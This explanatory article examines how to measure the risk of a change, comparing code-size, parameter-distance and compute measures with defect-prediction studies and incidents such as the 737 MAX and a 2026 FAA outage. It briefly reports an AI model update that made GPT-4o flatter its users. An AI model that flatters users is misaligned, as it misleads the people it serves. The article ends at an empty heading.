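# How to measure the risk of a change: code size, model updates and the alternatives used in safety review

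## What a measure of change risk is and why size became the default

Change risk is the chance that a change to a working system causes harmful behaviour, combined with how bad and how widespread that harm would be. The system may be a payment program, the software inside a medical pump, or a neural network that answers questions for millions of people. A measure of change risk is any rule that gives a proposed change a number or a category before it goes live, so that reviewers can decide how closely to examine it. The rules that are easiest to apply measure how much of the system the change alters.

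### How a change reaches users

In ordinary software the unit of change is the diff, a record of which lines a change adds, deletes or modifies. Developers also call the proposed change itself a diff or, on many platforms, a pull request. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's usual process. A developer submits a diff with a description and a test plan, and asks colleagues to review it. The reviewers comment on particular lines and the developer revises the diff, until the reviewers accept it or the developer abandons it. Automated tests check the code before it ships. Accepted code goes out in stages, first as a canary (a release to a small share of machines or users) and then more widely, while engineers watch logs and roll the change back if something breaks.

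Updates to a learned model go through a similar process, with one important gap. The model's behaviour comes from its parameters, which are numbers set during training, and developers update it by training it further. OpenAI described its process in detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), after it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model. The company starts from a base model and fine-tunes it on example answers written by people or existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Engineers test many minor adjustments to this process separately and combine them into one candidate. The candidate then goes through automated evaluations, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users.

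Model updates lack a diff that anyone can read. If `age >= 18` becomes `age >= 21` in a line of code, a reviewer knows what changed and for whom. A parameter is one number among billions and may play a part in almost any answer, so learning that one moved from 0.0312 to 0.0309 does not tell a reviewer which answers will differ. Fine-tuning also usually changes a great many parameters at once. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes Judge, Nitzberg and Russell to the effect that nobody can yet infer a model's behaviour from its parameters. Some tools compare the internal workings of two models, but they do not give a short list of edits either. According to Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), one such comparison can surface thousands of features (the units into which the tool decomposes a model), and perhaps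 only a small fraction of them matter for safety. That tool compares models of different designs, which is harder than comparing a model with its own updated version, so a routine update may produce fewer irrelevant features.

Developers can also change a deployed model without touching its parameters. They can alter its settings, such as how long it reasons before it answers, or its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. In April 2026 Anthropic traced complaints about its programming tool Claude Code to three such changes, as it explained in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. One was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100. It passed several weeks of internal testing, but when engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, one of them showed a 3% drop. Willison (2026) quotes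 another example from Anthropic's documentation for its Fable 5.2 model. Adding one sentence raised the share of runs in which the model consolidated duplicated code on small coding tasks from under 10% to about 75%. A reviewer can easily read a one-sentence change like this but cannot tell from reading it how much the model's behaviour will change.

### The four parts of change risk

It helps to split change risk into the probability that the change contains a mistake, the severity of the mistake, its reach (how many people or systems it touches), and how easily somebody can undo it. A crude way to combine them is to multiply:

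expected harm = probability of a mistake × harm per person per hour × people affected × hours until somebody undoes it

Suppose a change has a 1% chance of containing a mistake that would cost each of 1,000 users a dollar an hour and take an hour to reverse. Its expected harm is $10. A second change is a tenth as likely to contain such a mistake, but it goes to a million users and would take a day to reverse, so its expected harm is $24,000.

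The last factor includes the time it takes to notice the problem. OpenAI finished releasing its GPT-4o update on a Friday, judged by Sunday that the model was behaving badly, and on Monday began a full rollback that took around 24 hours. One of Anthropic's three changes contained a bug that made the model lose track of its earlier reasoning. The bug shipped on March 26 and took until April 10 to fix, partly because engineers needed over a week to find the cause. The formula also assumes that harm stops once somebody reverses the change, but harm sometimes continues.

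Size measures none of the four parts directly. Consider first a change to OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers. In a security advisory of 2002, OpenSSH published this correction:

```
- if (id < 0 || id > channels_alloc) {
+ if (id < 0 || id >= channels_alloc) {
```

The program keeps a table with `channels_alloc` entries numbered from zero, so the last valid number is one less than `channels_alloc`. The old line rejected numbers above `channels_alloc` but accepted the one equal to it, which points just past the end of the table. A logged-in user could exploit the error against a server, and a malicious server could exploit it against a client. Adding one character fixed it. Reversing the diff would restore the vulnerability, and because the fix and its reversal each remove one line and add one, counting lines can't distinguish them.

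The damage from such a slip depends on where it is in the code. In 2021 Compound, a lending service that runs on a blockchain, released an upgrade that, Rekt reported, had `>` where it needed `>=` in two places. The full upgrade was larger than those two errors, and reviewers had looked at it. The contract began to pay out enormously inflated rewards. Its rules required a vote before any fix could take effect, and Blockworks reported that after the fix ran, users still held some 200,000 wrongly claimed tokens, worth about $60 million at the price implied by its other figures.

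The second example runs the other way. A developer decides that a variable called `price` should have a clearer name:

```
- total = price * count
+ total = unit_price * count
```

Suppose a developer renames a variable that occurs on 4,000 lines. The diff deletes 4,000 lines and adds 4,000, which makes it 4,000 times the size of the OpenSSH fix. If the developer changes every occurrence, the program does exactly what it did before, because variable names are there for human readers.

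Changes like this are routine in large organisations. Wright's *Large-Scale Changes* describes how infrastructure teams at Google alter hundreds of thousands of references to an old name or pattern, and reports that most of these changes have "near-zero functional impact". The largest series removed more than a billion lines in three days, mostly from an obsolete part of the code. Google's tools cut such a change into pieces, run every test that depends on the files in each piece, and often send all the pieces to a single approver, who uses pattern-matching software to approve the expected edits and reads only the unexpected ones. Mechanical changes can still be risky. Wright notes that they are harder to make in languages such as Python, where no compiler rejects a bad edit before testing, and that Google's oversight committee has refused some as dangerous, such as a proposal to replace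 every `NULL` with `nullptr`.

### The size measures in use, and their appeal

The basic measure for software is lines of code. Churn adds the lines deleted to the lines added, and some teams divide it by the size of the file, because 40 changed lines matter more in a file of 50 lines than in one of 5,000. Other measures count the files touched or measure diffusion, which is how widely a change is spread across files, modules and subsystems. Reviewers often combine these measures informally. For example, *Small CLs*, Google's guide for its programmers (a CL, or changelist, is Google's name for a diff), treats 100 lines as usually reasonable and 1,000 as usually too large, but adds that 200 lines might be fine in one file and would usually be too much across 50 files.

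For models, the simplest measure is the number of parameters that an update changes, which some training methods keep small by freezing the rest. Parameter distance takes account of how far they move. If θ stands for the old parameters and θ′ for the new, it is

distance = √( Σ (θ′ᵢ − θᵢ)² )

that is, the square root of the summed squared differences. A billion parameters that each move by 0.0001 give a distance of about 3.2. So does a single parameter that moves by 3.2 while all the others stay put, and the formula cannot distinguish the two updates. The third measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that the developer spends on the update, which lawmakers have also adopted as a threshold for legal duties.

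Size measures caught on because they take almost no effort to compute and give consistent results. Two people who count the same diff get the same number, even if they disagree about whether the change is dangerous. The number is also available before release, when it can still affect the decision, while evidence of harm arrives afterwards.

Size is also attractive because it is a real indicator of how much work a change takes to check. Wright splits large changes because a test failure is easy to trace in a change of 25 files but very hard to trace in one of 10,000. Google allows reviewers to reject a change for its size alone. But review effort is different from risk of harm, and much of the confusion about size comes from treating one as a measure of the other. Google's guide says that smallness is "not a simplistic function on line count" and asks for one self-contained change. Beck comes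 closer to sorting changes by risk in *Structure & Behavior PRs*, where he asks programmers never to mix edits that reorganise code with edits that alter what it does. He expects reviewers to approve the first kind quickly.

A recent size rule shows how size comes to stand in for risk. *Pomona* (Williams, Evripiotis and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent at Bloomberg that finds small faults in a team's code and proposes repairs as pull requests, which a person must approve. Its initial target was about 10 lines per pull request. Over three months it produced 39 pull requests, with a median of 37 lines and a maximum of 168, counting additions and deletions. The team merged 32 of them. Of the seven it rejected, four were accidental duplicates, two had unwanted formatting, and one was closed without comment. Nine of the 39 exceeded 100 lines, typically because they applied one style rule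 to a whole file or directory, and the team merged more than half of those within the same business day. The team then raised the limit to 100 lines and added an automatic check that rejects anything longer.

That rule is sensible for a team that wants to keep its reviews short, but it isn't evidence about harm. Williams and colleagues report how fast the team merged the pull requests, not whether any of them later caused a fault. They acknowledge that size has limitations as a metric and call for better proxies for review effort. Used as a safety filter, the rule would block a harmless 168-line reformatting and let the OpenSSH diff through, whether applied or reversed.

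### Why triage matters more now

Rules of this sort mattered less when reviewers could read nearly everything. Adams and colleagues report that at Meta, lines of code per human-landed diff (one that a person, not a bot, submits to the codebase) rose by 105.9% in a year. Diffs per developer rose by 51%, and they attribute more than 80% of that rise to AI agents. If the two averages can be multiplied, each developer now sends out about three times as many lines as a year earlier. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell over the same period. Meta has responded by letting an automated system approve diffs that rank as low-risk on a learned score.

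Developers elsewhere report the same pressure on code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who answered the question, 60% said they met over-large changes more often since AI-assisted programming arrived, and 13% less often. About 47% said they more often fell short of the thorough review they wanted to give, and 19% less often. These are impressions from a single company, and fewer than one in ten of the people invited took part, but they are consistent with Meta's counts. Developers who used AI to help with review did not report less difficulty keeping up. Practitioners already consider more than size when they triage. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who weighed the evidence, scope, ownership and particular risks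 of an AI-written pull request.

### How to judge a measure

A good measure should give a higher score to changes with more expected harm. The OpenSSH fix and the renamed variable show only that size sometimes ranks changes wrongly. Size might still rank most changes correctly, and judging how well it does on average requires records of many past changes.

A measure of change risk can catch most harmful changes and still miss the worst ones. Suppose 20 of 10,000 changes are harmful, and a team reads only the largest 1,000. If those include 15 of the 20, the measure has a recall (the share of harmful changes that it flags) of 75%, which is good for reading a tenth of the changes, even if they are the longest ones. But if one of the five it missed does more damage than the other 19 together, most of the harm comes from a change the team never read. For safety-critical systems, catching the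 most damaging changes should matter more than recall.

People can also game a size limit by splitting a change, for example by cutting a 300-line change into three to meet a 100-line limit. Often the rule's makers want changes split, and Bloomberg's agent is instructed to do it. Splitting does no harm if the pieces are independent, but if the danger comes from their combination, each piece meets the limit and the whole is as risky as before. OpenAI's early assessment of its GPT-4o update described such a combination, in which several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone may together have made the model flatter its users. Bodkin and colleagues avoid the problem in their proposal for auditing AI research by defining a contribution by its purpose and effect, so that hundreds of separate commits can count as one.

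## Statistics from past software changes: does size predict defects?

Organisations that build large software systems record every change and every reported fault, and researchers using these records have found that larger changes generally went wrong more often. However, a line in a large change is much less likely to be faulty than a line in a small one. Reviewers who start with the large changes will therefore see the riskiest ones first, but they would find more faults per line read by starting with the small ones.

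### Three studies of a telephone switch

Much of the early evidence comes from the software for the 5ESS, a Lucent Technologies telephone switch. The software had millions of lines of code and took two decades to develop. Its engineers logged each fault or new feature as a request and split it into jobs for individual developers. For every edit, the version-control system stored the date, the developer and the number of lines added and deleted.

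In *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History*, Graves, Karr and colleagues (1998) used these records up to March 1994 to predict how many faults would appear in each of 80 modules over the next two years. The modules had about 1.5 million lines in total. A module's length did not improve the predictions once they knew how often developers had changed it. Their best model added up a contribution from every past change, gave the most weight to large and recent changes, and reduced each contribution by about 50% a year.

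In *Predicting Risk of Software Changes* (2000), Mockus and Weiss studied changes rather than modules. They estimated how likely a change request was to cause a failure from its size, how widely it was spread across the code, its purpose, the time it took and its developers' experience. According to Purushothaman and Perry's summary in *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, the probability of failure rose with the number of edits, lines added and subsystems touched. New features failed more often than repairs, which Mockus and Weiss attributed to repairs being smaller. A request could include many separate edits, so these results apply to units much larger than a typical diff.

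Purushothaman and Perry studied small changes after a consultant claimed that half of all one-line changes are wrong. In a 5ESS subsystem of nearly 2 million lines, they counted all the edits that one job made to one file as a single change, which gave 72,258 changes. They classed a change as an error if a later bug fix altered lines it had changed.

By this test, fewer than 4% of one-line changes caused an error. The share rose with size, to nearly 50% for changes of more than 500 lines. About half of all changes touched fewer than 10 lines, and 95% touched fewer than 50. Purushothaman and Perry suggest that the project's code inspections explain why so few one-line changes failed, so the rate could well be higher in a team that approves small changes with little review.

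The kind of edit also mattered. A single inserted line caused an error about 2% of the time and a single modified line nearly 5%, but in larger changes insertions caused more errors than modifications. The study found no credible evidence that deleting fewer than 10 lines caused errors, but its method could hardly have found any, because a later fix can't alter a line that has been deleted.

### Risk per change and risk per line

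Dividing the 5ESS error rates by the number of lines gives a different ranking:

one-line change: 0.04 ÷ 1 = 0.04 errors per line
500-line change: 0.50 ÷ 500 = 0.001 errors per line

A change of more than 500 lines is about twelve times as likely to contain an error as a one-line change, but each of its lines is about forty times less likely to be faulty. The fortyfold figure is rough, because the 4% is an upper limit and the 50% covers changes of any length above 500 lines. The 50% is also the share of changes with at least one error, so a change with three errors counts once. If errors occurred independently in each line, a 50% chance of at least one error would mean about 0.7 errors per change, and the ratio would be nearer thirty. Either way, the risk per line falls steeply as changes get larger. If every line carried the 4% risk of a one-line change, a 17-line change would already have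 an even chance of containing an error.

Which changes to review first depends on whether every review takes the same effort or longer changes take more. If a specialist has to run a fixed test on each change, a hundred tests on 500-line changes would cover about 50 faulty changes, while a hundred on one-line changes would cover at most 4. If the effort is reading time, a hundred 500-line changes take 50,000 lines of reading, and the same amount of reading spent on one-line changes would cover up to 2,000 faulty ones. In practice there would not be 50,000 one-line changes to read, since the 5ESS subsystem had only about 7,000 in its entire recorded history.

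Reviewers spend time opening a change and working out its context, then more time reading each line. On the 5ESS figures, reviewing small changes finds as many faults per hour as reviewing large ones if that first step takes as long as reading about 42 lines. The team should start with the large changes if it takes longer, and with the small ones if it takes less. This assumes that a reviewer who reads a faulty change notices the fault, which is more plausible for one line than for 500.

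### A budget of lines in eleven projects

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, 2013) compared the two orders on more than 250,000 changes from six open-source projects, including Mozilla and PostgreSQL, and five commercial ones. The study described each change by 14 measurements, which covered its size, how widely it was spread across the code, whether it repaired a defect, the history of the files it touched and the experience of its author. It then used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate the probability that the change would introduce a defect. Learned scores such as Meta's Diff Risk Score apply the same idea.

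The model flagged every change whose estimated probability of introducing a defect was above one half. It caught 64% of the defect-inducing changes, and 34% of the changes it flagged were defect-inducing. On an average open-source project, developers make 9.4 changes per working day, of which 1.9 introduce a defect. The model flags 3.4 of the 9.4 changes, and 1.3 of those flagged introduce a defect.

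The study then assumed that reviewers could read only 20% of all changed lines, and measured what share of the defect-inducing changes they would reach. Reading in random order, they would reach about 20%. Reading in order of predicted risk, highest first, they reached only 5% in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones. A few very large changes near the top of the list can use up the whole budget, so the model did worse than random order at choosing what to read, even though it was good at recognising risky changes.

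Kamei and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict defects per changed line and used its predictions to rank changes for review. This produced the often-quoted result that 20% of the effort, measured in changed lines, finds 35% of the defect-inducing changes. The figure was 28% for the open-source projects and 43% for the commercial ones. In Mozilla, the ranking did no better than chance at any review budget they tried.

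Some measurements predicted higher risk in one model and lower risk in the other. In the commercial projects, touching more files raised the probability that a change was defective but lowered the predicted number of defects per line. So a checklist is right to call changes across many files "riskier" if the team measures risk per change, but not if it measures risk per line.

### The dispute over starting small

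If small changes offer the most defects per line, a team may not need a trained model. Yang and colleagues tested this in 2016 on the six open-source projects, using data published by Kamei and colleagues. *Supervised vs Unsupervised Models* (Huang, Xia and Lo, 2017) describes Yang's method, which sorts changes by a single measurement and learns nothing from past defects. The best measurement was the length of the touched files before the change, with the shortest files first. This measures file size rather than diff size, but changes to short files also tend to be short. With inspection limited to 20% of the changed lines, this rule found 43% of the defective changes, and the trained per-line model found 31%.

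Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment and confirmed the result, then examined the effect on reviewers' workload. In every project most changes were small and a few were enormous. The largest change in one project, Columba, accounted for about 13% of that project's changed lines. A rule that starts with small files never reaches the enormous changes, so it uses up the review budget on many small ones. In a typical two-month test period, reviewers had to open 516 changes under the simple rule and 223 under the trained model. Both fit the same budget because it is measured in lines and doesn't include the effort of switching between changes.

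The simple rule also raised many false alarms. On average, it recommended 70 harmless changes before the first defective one, compared with about 4 for the trained model. For Mozilla, the figures were 185 and 8. Huang, Xia and Lo cite a survey in which developers called a fault-finding tool unacceptable if its first ten suggestions were all wrong.

They also compared the rankings by F1, a common summary of how well a model flags harmful changes. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged changes that really are harmful:

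F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This kind of average stays close to the lower of the two numbers. The team in the earlier example, which caught 15 harmful changes by reading the largest 1,000, had a recall of 75% but a precision of 1.5%, so its F1 was 0.03. Many false alarms therefore make F1 low, even when recall is high. Whether a team should care about F1 depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed fault.

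By F1 the simple rule lost its advantage over the trained model. Huang and colleagues then combined the two ideas. They first used logistic regression to pick out the changes that were probably defective, and then read those in order of size, smallest first. The averages for the six projects, all with 20% of the changed lines as the budget, were:

| Order of review | Defective changes found | Share of all changes opened | Precision | F1 | False alarms before the first defect |
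|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted defects per line (Kamei and colleagues) | 31% | 33% | 20% | 0.23 | 4 |
| Shortest files first (Yang and colleagues) | 43% | 60% | 16% | 0.22 | 70 |
| Flag first, then smallest changes first (Huang and colleagues) | 46% | 33% | 29% | 0.33 | 15 |

According to the column for changes opened, the shortest-files rule opened 60% of the changes and found 43% of the defective ones. Opening the same number at random would be expected to find about 60% of them. The changes the rule recommends are therefore safer than average, and it does well only because they are quick to read. The trained per-line model finds about as many defective changes as random picking would for the same number opened. Only the combined method picks changes that are riskier than average, and it still exceeded ten initial false alarms in three of the six projects.

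Fu and Menzies replied to Yang and colleagues in the same year and, according to Huang and colleagues, also found that trained models had better precision and F1. Fu and Menzies's own method used past defects to choose a single measurement to sort changes by. In a direct comparison, it found 42% of the defective changes but raised about 84 false alarms before the first defective change, so it shared the simple rule's main drawback.

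The result also depends on the budget. When Huang and colleagues cut it from 20% of the lines to 5%, the shortest-files rule found clearly more defects than the trained model in two of the six projects instead of five. Reading small changes first is defensible for a team that opens changes quickly and doesn't mind false alarms. But small changes are not the dangerous ones, and the rule doesn't help a safety team that can examine only a few changes in depth.

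### Volume against structure at Prime Video

A more recent study, *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), separated the size of a change from the complexity of the code involved. It used data from Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, which blocks all code releases during big live events and would prefer to block only the dangerous ones. The researchers started from 377 internal incident reports, in which engineers have to identify the changes responsible. After discarding doubtful cases, they had 149 risky commits (recorded changes), which they combined with 2,831 safe ones. The share of risky commits in this dataset matches the roughly 5% of Prime Video commits that lead to a reported incident.

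They described each commit by 28 features in three groups. Volume features counted lines and blocks added, deleted and modified, and files changed. Structural features described the code itself, for example how deeply its conditions nest, how many separate paths run through it and how many functions it defines. Qualitative features recorded the type of change and any violations of coding style. They trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, and retrained it with groups of features left out:

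| Features used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 0.926 | 0.788 | 0.846 |
| All except volume | 0.888 | 0.822 | 0.848 |
| All except structure | 0.873 | 0.736 | 0.781 |
| All except qualitative | 0.931 | 0.762 | 0.832 |
| Volume only | 0.541 | 0.608 | 0.565 |
| Structure only | 0.853 | 0.778 | 0.809 |
| Qualitative only | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.743 |

Removing the volume features did not make the model worse, and a model using only those features was by far the weakest. Kurup and colleagues conclude that raw volume is a noisy predictor and that the predictions depend mainly on structural complexity.

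The table supports a weaker conclusion. The volume-only model is poor by comparison but still useful, since 54% of the commits it flagged were risky, compared with 5% of all commits in the collection. Some of the other gaps are small. Removing structural features lowered F1 from 0.846 to 0.781, but this drop may partly be luck, because the full model's F1 varied by about 0.07 between the ten test groups, each with only about 15 risky commits. The gap between 0.809 and 0.565 is too wide for luck to explain.

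When a commit touched several files, the study averaged the features over the files. A commit that adds 10 lines to each of 100 files then has the same average as one that adds 10 lines to a single file, and the separate count of files only partly distinguishes them. The volume features are therefore a weak measure of total size. The structural features include a count of lines of code, so the result may partly show that the size of the surrounding code predicts incidents better than the size of the edit does.

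The way they split the data raises a further doubt. They divided the commits into ten groups without regard to date, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, so a model could learn from commits made after the ones it had to judge. They plan to test on later commits in future. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) shows how much the split can matter in a related problem, predicting which lines developers will later remove. One model scored 0.83 (where 0.5 is chance) when the lines were divided between training and test by file, and 0.72 when it learned only from the past. Lines from the same commit tend to be kept or removed together, so the split by file had in effect shown the model some of the answers. If something similar happened at Prime Video, the absolute scores are too high, and the structural features may have benefited more than volume did, because they can help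 a model recognise a particular piece of code.

### What size stands in for

Size may predict defects because it correlates with something else. Gurov ran into this kind of confounding in an early version of that research, where the variety of characters in a line seemed to be the strongest sign that the line would survive. A reader pointed out that longer lines have room for more different characters, and length turned out to explain 75% of the variation. The effect disappeared once the model included length. For changes, the confounding can run in either direction. Graves and colleagues found that the usual complexity measures tracked lines of code so closely that they added little. This is another reason to be careful with the contrast between structure and volume at Prime Video.

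The purpose of a change may also help predict defects. In the 5ESS data, repairs failed less often than new features and were also smaller. When Kamei and colleagues included size and other measurements in the same model, repairs were riskier than other changes in four of the six open-source projects. A repair is often a small edit to code that already had a defect, and a rule based on line count alone gives it a low risk score.

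Developers consider more than the chance of a bug when they judge a change's risk. *An Industrial Study on the Risk of Software Changes* (Shihab, Hassan and colleagues, 2012) reports on a year in which more than 450 developers at Research In Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry phone, marked over 7,000 of their own changes as risky or not. A risky change was one that needed extra review or testing, even if it contained no bug. For example, making an application save the user's work every minute instead of every 30 seconds is a tiny edit, but it affects every user.

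Doubling the number of lines added from its typical value raised the modelled probability that a developer called the change risky by 128%, and the probability that it introduced a bug by 180%. The number of lines added was the only important factor in the overall model for bugs, but for perceived risk, past bugs in the changed files and the number of people who had worked on those files also mattered.

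Yet the measurements together explained only 4.4% of the variation in what developers called risky. Adding the team's name raised this to 14.2%, and adding the individual developer's name raised it to 32.6%. Teams that worked on applications mostly called only large changes risky, while members of the user-interface team used the label for changes of any size that might affect other parts of the code.

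Of the changes that developers marked as not risky, 3.1% introduced a bug. The company kept its overall bug rate confidential, so it is hard to know how much better than guessing this is. Of the changes wrongly marked as safe, 71% had related changes, for example because they depended on code that other developers had recently modified, compared with only 7% of those rightly marked as safe. Shihab and colleagues conclude that developers knew about the related changes but underestimated the danger. These connections also cannot be seen from the number of lines in a diff.

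None of these statistics show what happens if a team makes its changes smaller. If the 4% error rate came simply from a change being one line long, splitting a 500-line change into 500 one-line changes would raise the expected number of errors from about 0.7 to 20, which is absurd because the final program would be the same. One-line changes have a high rate of error per line because they are often delicate alterations to existing logic, while long changes contain many routine lines. For the same reason, the lower risk of small changes as a whole does not prove that a team can cut its defects by splitting its work.

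### How researchers decide which change caused a defect

All these figures depend on labels marking which past changes were harmful, and researchers rarely know this directly. For most of the projects that Kamei and colleagues studied, the labels came from a procedure called SZZ, after its inventors Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. It searches the descriptions of changes for words such as "bug" and "fixed" to find repairs, and checks these against the project's database of reported bugs. It then looks up the last earlier change to the lines that each repair altered, and labels that change defect-inducing.

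The procedure can go wrong at each step. Kamei and colleagues labelled 5% of Mozilla's changes defect-inducing after checking them against bug reports, while an earlier team that skipped this check labelled about 30% in a small sample of Mozilla's history. A repair that only adds a forgotten check alters no existing line, so there is no line to trace back to an earlier change. A small change can also break code elsewhere in the program. Purushothaman and Perry acknowledge that they counted only errors in the lines a change had altered, which probably makes one-line changes look safer than they were.

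Tracing also biases results towards finding that size matters. Even if repairs fell on lines at random, a change that wrote 500 lines would be blamed for more defects than a change that wrote one, because more of its lines could later be repaired. This could account for some of the rise from 4% to 50% in the 5ESS data, though it cannot explain a fall in errors per line.

Refactoring, or reorganising code without altering what it does, causes another kind of mislabelling. If a developer moves a faulty line to another file and a colleague later repairs it, the procedure may label the move as the source of the fault. *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing* (Niu, Shao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in 21 open-source Java projects. The researchers wrote software to recognise lines that a developer had only moved, renamed or adjusted to match a renaming elsewhere, and traced those lines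 back to the change that introduced the fault. Of 12,594 lines labelled as bug-inducing, 1,676 were refactored lines. Tracing them back removed the label "buggy" from 145 commits and added it to 210 others.

One of their examples is like the renamed variable in the previous section. A commit that only added modifiers to declarations changed nine files, with 20 lines added and 20 removed, and an existing model based on size and similar measurements predicted a bug. Their method assumes that developers do such refactorings correctly, but earlier studies they cite found that commits containing refactoring are more likely to introduce bugs, perhaps because refactoring is often mixed with other work.

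Correcting the labels hardly affected the evidence on size. One of the six retested models, LApredict, uses only the number of lines added. It ranked a buggy commit above a clean one 69.4% of the time with the old labels and 69.0% with the new, where guessing gives 50%. Four models using all 14 of Kamei and colleagues' measurements scored between 68% and 72%. The best model, which reads the text of the code, reached 78%. By this test, the number of added lines alone does nearly as well as all 14 measurements together.

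Niu and colleagues nevertheless judge LApredict poor because its F1 was only 0.06. LApredict ranked commits reasonably well, but it seldom gave one a high enough score to call it buggy, so it caught just 3% of the buggy ones. F1 depends on the cutoff for flagging a commit, and a size rule with a well-chosen cutoff would do much better. If size gets a low F1 in one study and a high one in another, the difference may be due as much to the cutoff as to how well size predicts defects.

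### Counting defects without weighing them

Every study here counts each harmful change equally, however much damage it did. Kamei and colleagues chose to give all defects the same weight because the severity ratings in bug reports are unreliable, and they note that each defect was at least important enough for somebody to fix. A problem had to be more serious to appear in Prime Video's incident reports, but a brief fault and a long outage still count equally.

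The statistics therefore estimate only the probability of a mistake, not its severity, its reach or the time it takes to undo, which do not necessarily grow with size as the probability does. Purushothaman and Perry cite a single-character change that cost a company 1.6 billion dollars. In their table of error rates, it would count as just one of the fewer than 4% of one-line changes that went wrong.

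## Incidents in which a small change had a large effect

Reports on serious failures contain some of the information that defect counts leave out, because investigators trace the damage step by step back to a particular change. In the cases below, the change was small by at least one ordinary measure. The changes included one number in a control rule, one replaced device and a few sentences of instructions, and most had passed some form of review.

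### An aircraft's tail and a radio site in Arkansas

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tend to push the nose up. Boeing compensated with flight-control software called MCAS, which tilts the horizontal tail surface to bring the nose down. The safety analysis that Boeing gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) described a version that could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees each time it acted. Boeing then decided during flight testing that the aircraft needed similar help at low speed, where each degree of tail movement has less effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. According to the New York Times in 2019, the early version acted only when the aircraft was both at a steep angle to the airflow and under a strong g-force, while the later version needed only the steep angle, as measured by a single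 sensor.

On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software pushed the nose down for up to nine seconds at a time. Whenever the pilots reversed the movement with the switches on their control columns, the software waited five seconds and pushed again. They lost control after this had happened more than 20 times. A false sensor reading also activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

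Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS flight-control software as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would recognise and counter it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the simulator tests behind this rating had not reproduced a faulty sensor, which sets off several misleading alarms at once. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff had known the software's limit had been raised to 2.5 degrees, but key FAA certification engineers said they had not. Those engineers had assessed the danger using a limit about a quarter of that size.

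The facts of the second case are less settled. On November 13, 2026, a technician replaced one device at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and the FAA later stopped departures across the United States. The technician worked for L3Harris, the contractor that owns and runs the FAA's telecommunications network, and was moving the site from copper wire to fibre, which requires a device that translates between the old and new parts of the network. The device installed in El Dorado, made by Juniper, had a multicast feature turned on, which sends messages to many recipients at once. Juniper's parent company, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, says the device worked as L3Harris had configured it and did not need the feature for this job, according to AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*.

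The fullest account of the mechanism is the testimony to Congress of the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, reported in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. The technician had tried to install the device on October 21 and failed. When he returned in November, he did not know that the main fibre line had a fault, which kept the router from configuring itself properly. He "ultimately forced it through", in Bedford's words, and the device flooded the network with messages over a backup copper line. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, the FAA measured 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. That is only 200 to 250 a second, but it made older equipment unstable. Radio and radar signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. The trouble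 began around 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, and flights resumed at 8:15 p.m.

Counts of the cancelled flights differ in what they cover. The FAA counted about 12,462 on November 13, including 9,082 by major airlines. The flight-tracking company FlightAware counted 9,132, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. That is close to the FAA's number for major airlines, which suggests that FlightAware's count leaves out many smaller operators. The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue* gives the highest figure, more than 18,000 cancellations affecting over 1.5 million passengers, but it covers three days. Even the one-day counts overstate the effect of the ground stop, which did not cause all of that day's cancellations.

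The parties also disagree about the cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blames the contractor's configuration. Four days after the failure, Bedford said that the FAA had thought the multicast feature was disabled. The Straits Times' *US aviation authority pauses installation of gear tied to messy flight halt* reported that he had seen no sign that the installation had changed the setting. He has since called the event a bad installation, based on a preliminary analysis.

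When a senator asked Duffy why the work took place on a busy Friday, he said the department saw the site as one with "limited to no impact on the national airspace", according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control*. The FAA usually schedules maintenance at night for its major control facilities and by day for remote ones. This practice uses a site's importance as a guide to risk, much as line counts are used for code, and both guides fail when a small site or a small piece of code is connected to everything else.

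Scripps News' *Sources dispute FAA's account of oversight before nationwide ground stop* reports that an FAA memo of March 2025 also changed the review process. Contractors would notify the FAA of work instead of requesting permission, and the work would go ahead without FAA approval. Liaisons were still supposed to evaluate the severity and impact of each job, but sources said that a handful of them handled thousands of notifications. The FAA denies that this reduced oversight. Bedford said that a risk assessment had taken place, while the technicians' union said that nobody had asked its members to do one.

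### Confidence from earlier successes

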